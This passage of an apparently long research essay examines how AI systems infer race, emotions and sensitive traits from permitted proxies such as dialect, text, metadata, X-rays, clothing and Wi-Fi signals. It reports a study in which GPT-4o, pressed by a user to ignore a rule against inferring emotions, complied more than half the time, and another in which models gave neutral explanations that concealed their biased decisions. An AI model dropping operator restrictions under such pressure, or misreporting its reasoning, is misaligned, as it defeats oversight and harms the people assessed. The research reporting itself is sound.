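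These effects are small. Abdullah and Orji found that swapping trivial facts, such as whether the person likes red or blue, produced differences almost as large. The result for African American English is the more convincing one, because positive adjectives also became less likely. After Nigerian Pidgin, positive adjectives became more likely too, as did both "loud" and "quiet". That looks more like a model processing unfamiliar text poorly than a consistent prejudice. A language model had also translated the Nigerian sentences, although native speakers checked the translations. The study measured word probabilities, so it does not show how often a landlord's software would reject someone.

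The way a firm uses a model may matter as much as the model itself. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) reports more bias when a model compared tweets in two dialects than when it judged each tweet alone. Employers who use a model to rank applicants against each other are asking for this kind of comparison. Further training to treat both dialects alike reduced the bias for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to comparisons.

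Part of the cause may be that training data contains so little of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that it makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because filters remove it. The paper also notes that reward models, which score answers during training, often give lower scores to texts written in the dialect.

### Job applications without names

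Employers sometimes remove names from applications so that nobody can guess an applicant's race or sex. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether this works when a language model screens the applications.

Karvonen and Marks began with job applications that included names. With a simple prompt and a warning against discrimination, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet treated all groups almost alike. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

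The anonymous version omitted the names and included one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Some applicants had attended Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others had attended Georgetown or Emory, which are mainly white and in the same two cities. The models again treated the groups differently, so removing the names had not hidden race.

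Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college reveals more than race. Employers may rate one college above another, and Morehouse also signals sex because it is a men's college. The researchers' best evidence that race played a part is that the gap between the colleges shrank when they neutralised patterns of activity inside the models associated with race. They had identified those patterns using a separate dataset.

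This bias is the opposite of the one Hofmann and colleagues found, possibly because naming a historically Black college comes close to stating the applicant's race, and models trained on human feedback tend to respond favourably when race is explicit. Dialect is a less obvious signal, so that training may not change how models respond to it. If so, the same applicant could benefit from listing the college on their résumé but be penalised for using dialect in their cover letter. Neither study tested the two cues together.

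Karvonen and Marks also had the models explain their reasoning before each decision. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons that did not reveal the bias, even where the interview rates differed. To detect the bias, an inspector would have to change only the college on the application and compare the decisions.

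## Inferring emotions and mental states without the regulated signal

An employer who obeys the EU's ban on inferring emotions from workers' faces and voices can still use software to infer emotions from their words. How much accuracy the employer loses depends on how much a face or voice adds to those words. Researchers can estimate this by giving a model the same recorded conversation as text, sound or video and comparing how often it identifies the right emotion in each format.

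### Text, voice and face on the same recordings

Most such tests use three datasets. IEMOCAP contains conversations between pairs of actors in a laboratory, MELD consists of lines from the television series *Friends*, and CMU-MOSEI contains online videos of people giving their opinions. Observers labelled the emotions in the recordings, and a model's answer counts as correct when it matches their label.

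*Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2025) reports the accuracy of one trained system with different combinations of inputs.

| Input | MELD | IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 42.3% | 52.1% |
| Face and voice | 48.7% | 58.3% |
| Text | 58.1% | 66.2% |
| Text and voice | 62.5% | 72.9% |
| Text, voice and face | 64.8% | 74.3% |

Text alone beat the face and voice together by 8 to 9 points. It also reached about nine-tenths of the full system's accuracy, but that ratio overstates how much text contributes, because a program that always answered "neutral" would be right on about 47% of the lines in MELD. Text alone scored 11 points higher than such a program, all three inputs together scored nearly 18 points higher, and the face and voice without the text scored less than 2 points higher.

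*Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (Li, Funakoshi and Okumura, 2025) found a larger advantage for text. It reported weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 score for each emotion according to how common that emotion is. On the MELD dataset, the face scored 37.8, the voice 47.3, text 66.1 and the combination 67.8. On the IEMOCAP dataset, text scored 68.7 and the combination 72.4. The text model was also given the lines before and after the one it was classifying, so its score reflects the whole exchange. The audio model picks up the sounds that make up words as well as tone, so the voice score doesn't measure tone alone.

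An employer today could use a general model instead of training one. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio and Video Mislead*, tested three small general models that accept text, sound and video. Each model read the transcript of a line and up to ten earlier lines. Adding the voice raised accuracy for every model on both MELD and IEMOCAP, by 0.3 to 4.1 points, although two of the six gains were not statistically significant. Adding the face without the voice helped in only two of the six cases. On MELD, the best model scored 61.9% from text alone and 62.8% with text, voice and face. The other two scored below 45% with every combination of inputs, worse than a program that always answered "neutral".

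Adding the speaker's voice did not always help a more capable model identify emotions. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-audio single lines with and without the sound. On MELD, the sound lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 58.0% with a simple prompt, and from 60.6% to 54.0% with a more detailed one. On eNTERFACE, a dataset of sentences written to express particular emotions, it raised accuracy from 84.7% to 87.3% with the simple prompt and from 81.4% to 90.7% with the detailed one. On CMU-MOSEI, the only one of the three datasets with unscripted speech, accuracy was about 54% from the transcript alone.

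Video sometimes scores higher than text. In *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025), where models named emotions freely instead of choosing from a short list, video scored 55.6%, text 54.8% and audio 47.2%. A survey, *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025), finds that models that actually use sound and video score highest on average across the common datasets. Text's advantage may therefore shrink as models improve.

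These tests probably overstate how well office emails would replace a webcam. Scriptwriters put emotions into words so that an audience can follow the story, whereas employees often have good reason to leave emotions out of their emails. The tests also compare a face with the words spoken at the same moment, but a webcam can record someone silently reading a spreadsheet, when there are no words to analyse.

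### Felt, perceived and acted emotion

A model that scores 60% on MELD agrees with observers about fictional characters' emotions 60% of the time. The score does not show whether the model could tell what a real speaker feels. Testing that would require asking the speaker.

El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, made that comparison using two ratings. Valence runs from negative to positive, and activation from calm to excited. They measured agreement by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

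$$\text{CCC}=\frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\mu_x-\mu_y)^2}$$

Here *ρ* is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ratings, *σ* is the spread of each set and *μ* is its average. The CCC is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike the ordinary correlation, it falls if one set is consistently higher than the other.

The most realistic data came from MuSE, a collection of 273 unscripted monologues whose speakers rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. El-Tawil and colleagues trained models on observers' ratings of podcasts, then tested them on MuSE against both the speakers' own ratings and observers' ratings.

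| Model and rating | CCC with observers | CCC with speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Voice model, activation | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Text model, activation | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Voice model, valence | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Text model, valence | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because observers rated short segments and speakers rated whole monologues. Still, the voice model predicted fairly well how agitated speakers seemed to observers, though it could barely predict how agitated they said they felt. The human observers were no better at judging how agitated speakers felt. Text predicted whether speakers felt good or bad better than voice did, but its predictions were only modestly accurate.

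An employer who wants to find angry workers needs both ratings, since anger and sadness are both negative and differ mainly in activation. Software limited to text would therefore find it easier to detect that someone seems unhappy than to tell whether they are angry or sad. Voice recordings would help it predict which emotion other people would perceive, but the MuSE results give little reason to think they would reveal what the worker actually feels.

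On IEMOCAP, observers and speakers agreed much more closely, with a CCC of 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. But those speakers were actors who rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were in much the same position as the observers.

Agreement also depended on the subject. A language model's valence predictions reached a CCC of 0.8 with speakers' own ratings when the subject of the monologue mattered greatly to them, but the CCC was close to zero when it mattered little. The same model had rated how important each subject was, so part of the pattern may reflect which texts were easy for it to interpret. If the pattern holds, software would infer more about a writer's feelings from an email about a refused promotion than from one about booking a meeting room.

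### The dispute over reading faces

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether faces reliably reveal emotions. The European Commission's Guidelines on prohibited practices cite the most influential review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). The review covers more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, and concentrates on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

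The review tests the common view that each of these emotions has its own facial expression. A scowl is good evidence of anger only if people usually scowl when angry and rarely scowl otherwise. Barrett and colleagues find that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that neither condition holds well enough to diagnose anger. Some people smile or keep a straight face when angry, and others scowl because they are concentrating or confused.

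Barrett and colleagues call these two problems limited reliability and lack of specificity. They add a third, limited generalizability, because researchers have not adequately studied how expressions vary with culture and situation. Recital 44 of the AI Act lists the same three problems, in nearly the same words, as reasons for concern about emotion recognition.

Supporters of the opposing "basic emotion" theory accept that expressions vary, but argue that each emotion has a typical expression. They attribute many exceptions to social rules or to people suppressing what they feel. The best evidence for some link between faces and feelings comes from averages across many people. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to 2,185 evocative videos. The average facial reaction to a video closely predicted the average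 reported feeling, although individuals varied widely.

Both findings can be true, because averaging removes much of the variation between people. An employer who scores named employees relies on individual readings, where that variation remains. Basic emotion theory's explanation for the variation gives the employer little reason to trust those readings, since people often have to hide their feelings at work.

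Even acted expressions of the same emotion vary. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. Fear, happiness and surprise were the only emotions their faces showed with moderate reliability and specificity.

### Whether the objection applies to text

The same three problems can affect text. An angry employee may write a polite email, and a complaints officer may quote other people's angry words without being angry. What counts as blunt also varies between offices, languages and dialects. The evidence on dialect in hypothetical hiring decisions suggests that a model may penalise some writers for how they normally write.

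*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well outsiders identify emotions in social media posts. In the study, 123 Americans submitted a total of 729 of their own posts and labelled each with the emotions it expressed, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Other people and five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then labelled the same posts.

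| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People unlike the author in age, sex or race | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| People like the author in all three | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Precision is the share of a labeller's choices that the author had also chosen, and recall is the share of the author's choices that the labeller found. The models had higher recall than people but no higher precision. On average, about 62% of the labels that the models applied were ones the author had not chosen.

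The test was hard because it had many categories, and a model that chose "annoyance" when the writer chose "anger" got no credit. Over half the posts also included images, so the test did not measure inference from text alone. But the writers were reporting what their posts expressed, which should be easier to recognise than what they privately felt. The results therefore give an employer little reason to trust emotion scores for individual messages.

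People can state an emotion and its cause in an email ("I'm furious about the new rota"), which they cannot do with a facial expression alone. Software that finds such statements is reporting an opinion the writer chose to express, which is much easier than inferring a hidden feeling. The scientific objection applies fully when the software goes beyond what people wrote and scores their mood, whatever input it uses. That objection is therefore a poor reason to ban emotion inference from faces while permitting it from text.

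### From voices to transcripts

Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* names HireVue, Cognisess, Emotiv and Cogito among the developers of tools said to reveal workers' emotional or mental states. These tools analyse facial expressions, tone of voice, posture or brain activity, all of which the ban can cover. Sentiment analysis uses text instead, rating it as positive or negative or assigning it particular emotions. An employer can run it on chat messages, emails or call transcripts, then average the scores for each person or team.

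A simple sentiment program looks up each word in a list of emotional ratings and averages the ratings. It works poorly on a message such as "Okay", which may have no rating, and on words whose meaning depends on context. When Jing and Laban tested this kind of averaging on MELD, it identified 18.8% of emotions correctly, compared with 60.1% for GPT-audio reading transcripts.

To apply sentiment analysis to a phone call, a company first transcribes the call with speech recognition software. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, call this a cascaded system, because a language model then receives only the transcript. An end-to-end model takes in the sound directly, so it can use intonation, emphasis, pauses, laughter and the presence of several speakers, most of which a plain transcript leaves out. For example, a transcript of "Fine, I'll do it"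 doesn't show whether the speaker was cheerful or angry.

The loss is greatest when words and tone conflict. Jing and Laban found that adding the sound corrected a misleading transcript in almost a quarter of the MELD lines where the two disagreed. The sound must also have misled the model elsewhere, since overall accuracy fell. All four datasets discussed so far that pair speech with observers' labels of named emotions are also likely to have cleaner transcripts than a noisy call centre would, where recognition errors could remove further clues.

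Transcription can protect workers too. He et al. had GPT-4o decide whether to promote a construction worker based on a recording of the sentence "I consider myself a great construction worker". It recommended promotion for 65% of 20 synthetic male voices and 35% of 23 female ones, though they found less bias, or none, in some variations of the test. A cascaded system would have given the language model the same transcript each time, so the voice could not have affected the decision. They therefore recommend giving a model access to sound only if its task requires it.

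The same design also takes emotion analysis outside the ban as the European Commission interprets it, at least if the transcript contains no notes on tone, such as "sighs" or "raises voice".

The ban allows a company to analyse the sound of its customers' voices, but the same recordings also include its employees. Wolters Kluwer argues that such companies need safeguards to avoid detecting employees' emotions as well.

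### Emotion detection in general models

An employer may not need to buy an emotion recognition product. A study by He and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, a general model with no special training in emotion recognition, could distinguish happy voices from angry ones. They used 174 clips of actors saying emotionally neutral sentences, so the words gave no clue to the emotion. The researchers instructed the model to refuse any task that involved inferring emotions at work or in education. They then sent a user message that described a conversation between a client and a paralegal and pressed the model to ignore any restrictions.

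GPT-4o refused in 43% of cases. When it answered, it correctly identified 84.6% of the happy clips and 48.3% of the angry ones. The model did distinguish the two groups, since it called only 15.4% of the happy clips angry, although its accuracy on the angry clips was no better than random guessing between two possible answers. If there had been equal numbers of each, about three-quarters of its "angry" answers would have been correct.

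He and colleagues count every answer as a failure to follow the instructions. That is debatable, because the recorded speaker was apparently a client, and the EU ban protects workers. More importantly, they found that a general audio model could infer emotions that the words did not reveal, and that an instruction not to do so stopped it less than half the time. When they gave it only the transcript, it always refused.

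General text models also represent emotions internally. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, trained small classifiers to identify the emotion of a text from the internal activity of Qwen and Llama models, without changing the models. With seven possible labels, the best classifier was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 78.7% when the same underlying model was asked directly. For the smallest model, the figures were 71.7% and 51.0%, so its internal activity contained information about emotions that was missing from its answers.

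Those percentages measure agreement with another Qwen model, which had supplied the labels and written or rewritten many of the texts, so they do not show what any author felt. They still suggest that a developer cannot easily sell a capable language model without the ability to classify emotional language, because that ability develops during ordinary training.

### Mental states from the eyes and heart

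Chile is among the countries with laws that protect neural data, and in 2023 Emotiv had to delete a former Chilean senator's brain data. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) argues that such laws are too narrow because other sensors also reveal mental states. Eye tracking shows what catches someone's attention, and heart rate can indicate emotional arousal. A virtual reality headset that records both could detect that a user's heart sped up while they looked at a particular advertisement.

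Magee and colleagues report that more than one in five Americans regularly use a fitness wearable. They reviewed the privacy policies of 17 makers of brain-reading devices, headsets and wearables. All the brain-reading and fitness companies collected data that could reveal mental states in at least some circumstances. Five of the six headset companies either said they did so or had policies vague enough to allow it.

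Magee and colleagues also cite research that used brain, eye and heart data to predict sexual orientation, personality, drug use and mental health conditions. They describe the accuracy as "remarkable", but a study's accuracy depends on what it counts as correct. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that emotion researchers often record these signals while deliberately provoking a feeling. The correct answer is then either what participants report feeling or what the experiment was meant to make them feel. In the second case, a model could score well by recognising which film clip someone was watching, even if the clip left them unmoved.

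Heart rate also has the specificity problem that Barrett and colleagues describe for faces. It rises when someone is frightened, delighted or climbing stairs. The headset user whose heart sped up may have liked the advertisement or found it disgusting. Context can narrow the possibilities, so combining signals matters more than any single sensor. In Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, Ienca and Farahany similarly warn that companies can combine neural data with other digital records to infer someone's mental health or politics.

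The evidence supports the view that non-neural signals reveal something about mental states, but it does not establish that they reveal as much as brain recordings do. Testing this would require an experiment like those on MELD, with brain, eye and heart recordings from the same people and a separate score for each type of recording. The answer might also differ by mental state, since eye tracking is an obvious way to measure attention but a poor way to measure sadness.

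Whether switching sensors avoids the law depends on the jurisdiction. An employer in the EU does not avoid it by replacing an EEG headband with a wristband that infers stress from heart rate, because the European Commission counts both signals as biometric and does not accept general stress monitoring at work. In California, the same switch may take the data outside the legal definition of neural data.

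Magee and colleagues propose protecting "cognitive biometric data", which would include neural data and any other biometric or biosensor data that could reveal mental states. This would bring the wristband and the headset under the same rule as the headband. But they deliberately limit the term to data from the body, whereas a broader proposal for "mental data" covers any data from which someone could infer a mental state. Their definition would therefore not cover typed messages that a company uses to estimate stress.

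## Inferring traits and identity from metadata, movement and images

A definition limited to the body leaves out metadata as well as typed messages. Metadata is data about a communication or activity, such as its time, place and contacts, rather than its content. Phone companies, app makers and websites all hold it. Other permitted inputs show the body but not the feature that a rule names. For example, an X-ray does not show skin colour, and footage of someone's back does not show their face.

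### Likes and phone calls

The best-known study of behavioural records, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. Users click Like to show approval of something, such as a band, a brand or a slogan. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They compressed the columns into at most 100 numbers per person, which captured the Likes that tended to occur together, and used a regression to predict each trait from those numbers.

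| Groups the model had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black and white users | 0.95 |
| Men and women | 0.93 |
| Gay and straight men | 0.88 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 |
| Lesbian and straight women | 0.75 |
| Users whose parents separated before they were 21, and the rest | 0.60 |

The predictions rarely rested on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular Likes that correlated slightly with being gay, such as Britney Spears. Even one randomly chosen Like made the predictions better than chance, and each additional Like improved them by a little less than the one before.

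The study's summary gives the figure for gay and straight men as correct "in 88% of cases". This figure is an AUC, so each case is a pair of men, one gay and one straight, and the model scored the gay man higher in 88% of pairs. Finding gay men in a population is harder because the trait is rare, and only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. If the model's scores followed bell curves of equal width in both groups and the cut-off were set to find 80% of the gay men, only 15% of the men it flagged would be gay. With a stricter cut-off, half of the flagged men could be gay, but the model would find only about a quarter of the gay men.

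The study's labels are another weakness. Kosinski and colleagues took sexual orientation from a profile field in which users stated whether they were interested in men or women, so every man in the gay group had disclosed his orientation on Facebook. Men who keep it secret may also avoid Likes that would reveal it, so the model might do worse on the people with the most to lose from exposure. The researchers assigned race labels by looking at profile pictures.

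Phone calls can reveal a trait more directly because many numbers belong to organisations with a single purpose. In an early report on their Stanford research, Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler (2014) described 546 volunteers who installed an app that submitted their phone logs. The researchers looked up the 33,688 numbers in the logs in public business directories and identified 18% of them. More than half the volunteers had at least one call with a health service, and 8% had one with a religious organisation.

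The researchers could check their guesses about religion because some volunteers stated theirs on Facebook. They assumed that people belonged to the religion whose organizations they phoned most, and were right for 11 of 15. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, and always guessing the most common religion might have done nearly as well.

Combinations of calls were more revealing. One volunteer spoke at length with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy and rang a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another called a shop specialising in a type of semi-automatic rifle and the customer service line of a company that makes it. Public sources confirmed that the first volunteer had a heart condition and the second owned a gun. The researchers chose not to contact three others, including one whose calls suggested multiple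 sclerosis and one whose calls suggested an abortion.

Mayer, Mutchler and John Mitchell published the full study in 2016. It covered more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from over 800 volunteers, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). American law made such records easier for government agencies to obtain than the content of calls, partly on the assumption that nobody could infer sensitive details from them. The study disproves that assumption, which takes only a few confirmed cases. It does not give an error rate for health or gun ownership, and the researchers call their dataset small and unrepresentative in a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016). Someone who calls a cardiologist may be arranging care for a parent, and patients who book appointments online don't appear in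 call records.

### Location, apps and advertisements

Recent studies of movement report much weaker results than the Likes study. In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026) used a week of smartphone location data from 5,000 residents of Shenzhen, China. They reduced each person's movements to 18 measures, such as how far they ranged and how often they returned to the same places. A model trained on these measures reached an AUC of 0.71 for above-median income, but only about 0.55 for sex, being 40 or older, and white-collar work.

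Wang and colleagues acknowledge that those figures are not an upper limit. The 18 summary measures can miss a weekly visit to a mosque or a clinic, which might reveal more than all of them together. However, the income result could be too high, because the attributes came from the data's operator rather than from the residents. If the operator had estimated income from people's addresses or movements, the test would be partly circular.

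The researchers also tested whether knowing these attributes helps predict where someone will go next, a task companies care about. Given six days of a person's history, a language model picked the right destination from 100 candidates 18.5% of the time. Adding the person's age, sex, occupation and income raised this to 19.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A rule that withheld those four attributes would have barely reduced accuracy, but the company would still hold a location history from which it could infer something about income.

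Links between movement and personal traits also vary by place and over time. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (Uğurel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses travel diaries from the Seattle region, which include the purpose of each trip and who came along. Richer people there used public transport more, probably because many office workers commute to the city centre. A model trained on Seattle data would probably draw the wrong conclusion in a city where the rich drive and the poor take the bus. Adding more detailed measures of travel improved predictions less when the researchers trained a model on diaries from 2017 and 2019 and tested it on diaries from 2023, after the pandemic had changed how people travel.

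Language models may reduce the need for local training data. *HiCoTraj* (2025) uses one to infer age, sex and income from a description of someone's movements, without any labelled examples. People who have no such data can therefore make these inferences, but a model's general knowledge about who takes the bus may be wrong for a particular city.

Mental health seems hard to infer from a phone's location and app records. *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms* (Aalbers, Costanzo and colleagues, 2026) followed 217 Dutch adults for up to 43 days. Half had a diagnosis or symptoms of depression or anxiety. Of 46 measures, only the number of longer journeys was useful in every round of testing. Symptomatic people made fewer of them. A model using that measure had a median AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.51 for one that used only age, sex and education.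 Each round tested only about 43 people, so these figures are rough. An employer screening its workforce would find the task harder, because far fewer than half the staff are likely to have symptoms.

Content revealed much more than location in *Utilizing Machine Learning for Predicting PrEP Use Status*, a study that collected both from the same phones. Researchers tried to predict which young adults from sexual and gender minorities took PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. With location data, their best type of model had an F1 score of 0.70 for people who took PrEP and 0.52 for those who did not. With the text participants typed in any app, the scores were 0.84 and 0.82. This gives some support for laws that protect content more strictly than metadata, at least for traits that people write about.

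A behavioural record may also describe more than one person. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) tests how well purchases predict sex, age, race and health among 4,248 Amazon customers. Its health questions cover conditions such as diabetes in the customer, anyone in their household or anyone who shares the account. This wording is sensible because people buy things for each other, but a positive prediction about diabetes may therefore concern the customer's husband. An insurer that used such a model to price the customer's own policy would make a mistake that the model's accuracy score does not capture.

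Advertisements can reveal what a platform has learned about its users. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, studied more than 435,000 ads that Facebook showed to 891 Australians between 2021 and 2023. Volunteers collected the ads through a browser extension and answered a questionnaire about themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each ad, summarised what each browsing session suggested about the user, and combined the summaries into a profile. Gemini correctly inferred sex for 75% of users and party preference, from five options, for 40%. It inferred the exact income bracket for only 9%, no better than guessing.

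Those scores look better than they should because Chen and colleagues compared them with guesses based on national statistics, and the volunteers were not typical Australians. Always guessing the more common sex in the census was right for only 36% of them. Someone who knew this could have scored about 64% by always guessing the other sex, without seeing any ads. Newer models extract more. On a sample of 100 browsing sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash identified the user's sex in 60% of cases and GPT-5 in 76%, slightly above the 74% average for six human readers.

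In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive topics such as political beliefs, religious practices and sexual orientation. Chen and colleagues argue that the information remains available because the system that decides who sees an ad still learns from users' behaviour. This is plausible and fits the earlier audit of Facebook's audience tools. But the study's ads date from both before and after the change, so the overall figures cannot show how much difference it made.

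### Race in X-rays

An inspector can at least guess where to look for a proxy in purchases or journeys, but specialists could not do the same with medical images. Radiologists do not normally see anything in an X-ray that tells them a patient's race. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained image-recognition models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in 2022, with the radiologist Judy Gichoya as first author. The models reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Their performance held up on images from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

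The researchers tested a series of possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body mass index alone | AUC of 0.55 |
| Differences in disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | AUC of 0.61 |
| Breast tissue, in mammograms | Predict race from breast density | AUC of 0.61 |
| Bone density | Cap the brightness of the image, which hides differences in dense bone | Models still identified race |
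| One part of the body | Hide or isolate regions of the image | No single region accounted for the result |
| Visible anatomy | Filter out coarse or fine detail | Models still identified race in some images that experts could not recognise as X-rays |

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the models were not relying on such proxies. The tests make it unlikely that any one of these factors explains most of the result, but they are less persuasive as evidence that the models weren't relying on a mixture of many weak cues.

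Later research suggests that part of the signal comes from the circumstances of the scan or the mix of patients rather than from anatomy. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (2024), William Lotter found that technical factors in how hospitals took and processed the images influenced models' predictions of race in two widely used collections of chest X-rays. Those factors can differ between groups if, for example, one group is more often X-rayed at the bedside with a portable machine. However, a single hospital's habits cannot fully explain the signal, because the original models also worked on images from elsewhere.

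Grant Duffy and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found that models using ultrasound videos of the heart, by contrast, could identify sex quite well (an AUC of 0.85) but race only poorly (0.63 to 0.71). When the researchers changed the mix of ages and sexes within each racial group in the training data, the AUC for race varied between 0.53 and 0.85, so much of the models' apparent ability to recognise race probably came from recognising age or sex. Neither study identifies a single source for the signal in X-rays, and there may not be one.

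A regulator could not have listed this proxy as a forbidden input, because nobody knew it existed and nobody can yet say exactly what it is. A hospital that applied the US housing department's proposed test for close proxies to its X-rays in 2019 would have concluded in good faith that it passed.

An inspector can detect a proxy for race in medical images without knowing what the proxy is, by training a separate model to predict race from the same images. This requires a record of the patients' race. The test shows only that a model can extract race from the images, not that a program for diagnosing pneumonia uses it.

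### Searching footage without faces

In 2019, San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition, and other cities followed. Marketplace (2025) reported that no federal rule governed the technology, but at least a dozen states limited its use. Fortune (2025) reported that Virginia and New Orleans had reversed their early bans. According to The Marshall Project (2025), police in San Francisco and Austin got around their cities' bans by having agencies in places without one run the searches.

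Software called Track offers another way round input-based prohibitions. The American company Veritone makes it and sells it to police for searching video. An investigator picks attributes from a menu that includes body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories, and Track lists possible matches to review. In a demonstration that BGR describes, the investigator looked for someone with a backpack and a grey, long-sleeved top. Track does not supply a name, but police may be able to get one from a number plate, a card payment or a single clear sighting elsewhere in the footage.

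Track had 400 customers in May 2025, including police departments and universities, according to eDiscovery Today's *New Type of AI* (2025). Biometric Update's *US police tracking people using AI that identifies non-biometric attributes* adds that federal attorneys at the Department of Justice had used it in criminal investigations, and that the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense were also customers. Veritone had not disclosed which parts of those departments used Track or what they used it for.

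These reports draw on an investigation by MIT Technology Review, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The American Civil Liberties Union told the magazine that Track was the first non-biometric tracking system it had seen used at scale in the United States, and warned that it raised many of the same privacy concerns as facial recognition. Veritone replied that Track helps police sort through footage faster and is not a general surveillance tool. That is a fair description of a single search, but speed also changes which searches are worth doing. A detective who would not spend three weeks tracing a protester's route home through dozens of cameras might well do it if it took only an afternoon.

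The press reports give no error rate for Track. Research on similar systems suggests that they rely heavily on clothing. Gu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification with RGB Modality Only*, tested a system that matches images of people from different cameras. On one dataset, its top match was always right when people wore the same clothes in both images, but right only about 55% of the time when they had changed. Such software is therefore better suited to following someone through a city for an afternoon than to recognising them a month later. It can also confuse people who dress alike, which is a serious risk where many people wear a uniform or the same team's shirt.

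The Marshall Project notes that Track does not let users search by skin colour. The company has imposed this small input-based prohibition on itself, and it has the usual weakness that permitted inputs can stand in for the prohibited one. Users can still search by hair colour and style, and some hairstyles are strongly associated with race. They can also search by gender, which is itself a protected attribute in many laws.

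A ban's definitions determine whether it covers such a search. San Francisco's ordinance covers technology that identifies people from their faces, so it does not cover a search for a backpack. A ban on biometric identification might cover a search by body size, since that is a physical characteristic, but it would not cover a search for a backpack either.

### Wi-Fi signals

Researchers have also identified people without a camera. A body changes the radio waves that pass through a room, and Wi-Fi equipment measures these changes to keep connections fast. Devices send these measurements unencrypted under widely used Wi-Fi standards. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) cites earlier research showing that someone can use them to identify users, recognise gestures and locate people.

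Published tests report high accuracy. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) identified 197 volunteers with almost 100% accuracy, even when the volunteers walked in different ways. *WhoFi* (Avola and colleagues, 2025) reached 95.5% accuracy on an existing dataset of 14 people, who wore a T-shirt, added a coat or carried a backpack.

In both tests, the system compared each signal with earlier recordings of the same people. It chose among 197 known people in one test and 14 in the other, which is much easier than recognising one person among thousands of strangers who pass a café. The recordings also came from controlled settings, whereas in a real building furniture gets moved and crowds gather. The results are most relevant to places such as offices, where the same people return every day and an employer could collect the recordings it needs.

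## Removing the hidden information from data and models

A building manager might want to use Wi-Fi measurements to count the people in a room without learning who they are. A lender might want to use bank transactions without the information they carry about race. Both need to remove one kind of information and keep the rest. They can delete or transform inputs, or rewrite them if they are text. They can also leave the data unchanged and correct the model's decision.

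### Deleting suspicious columns

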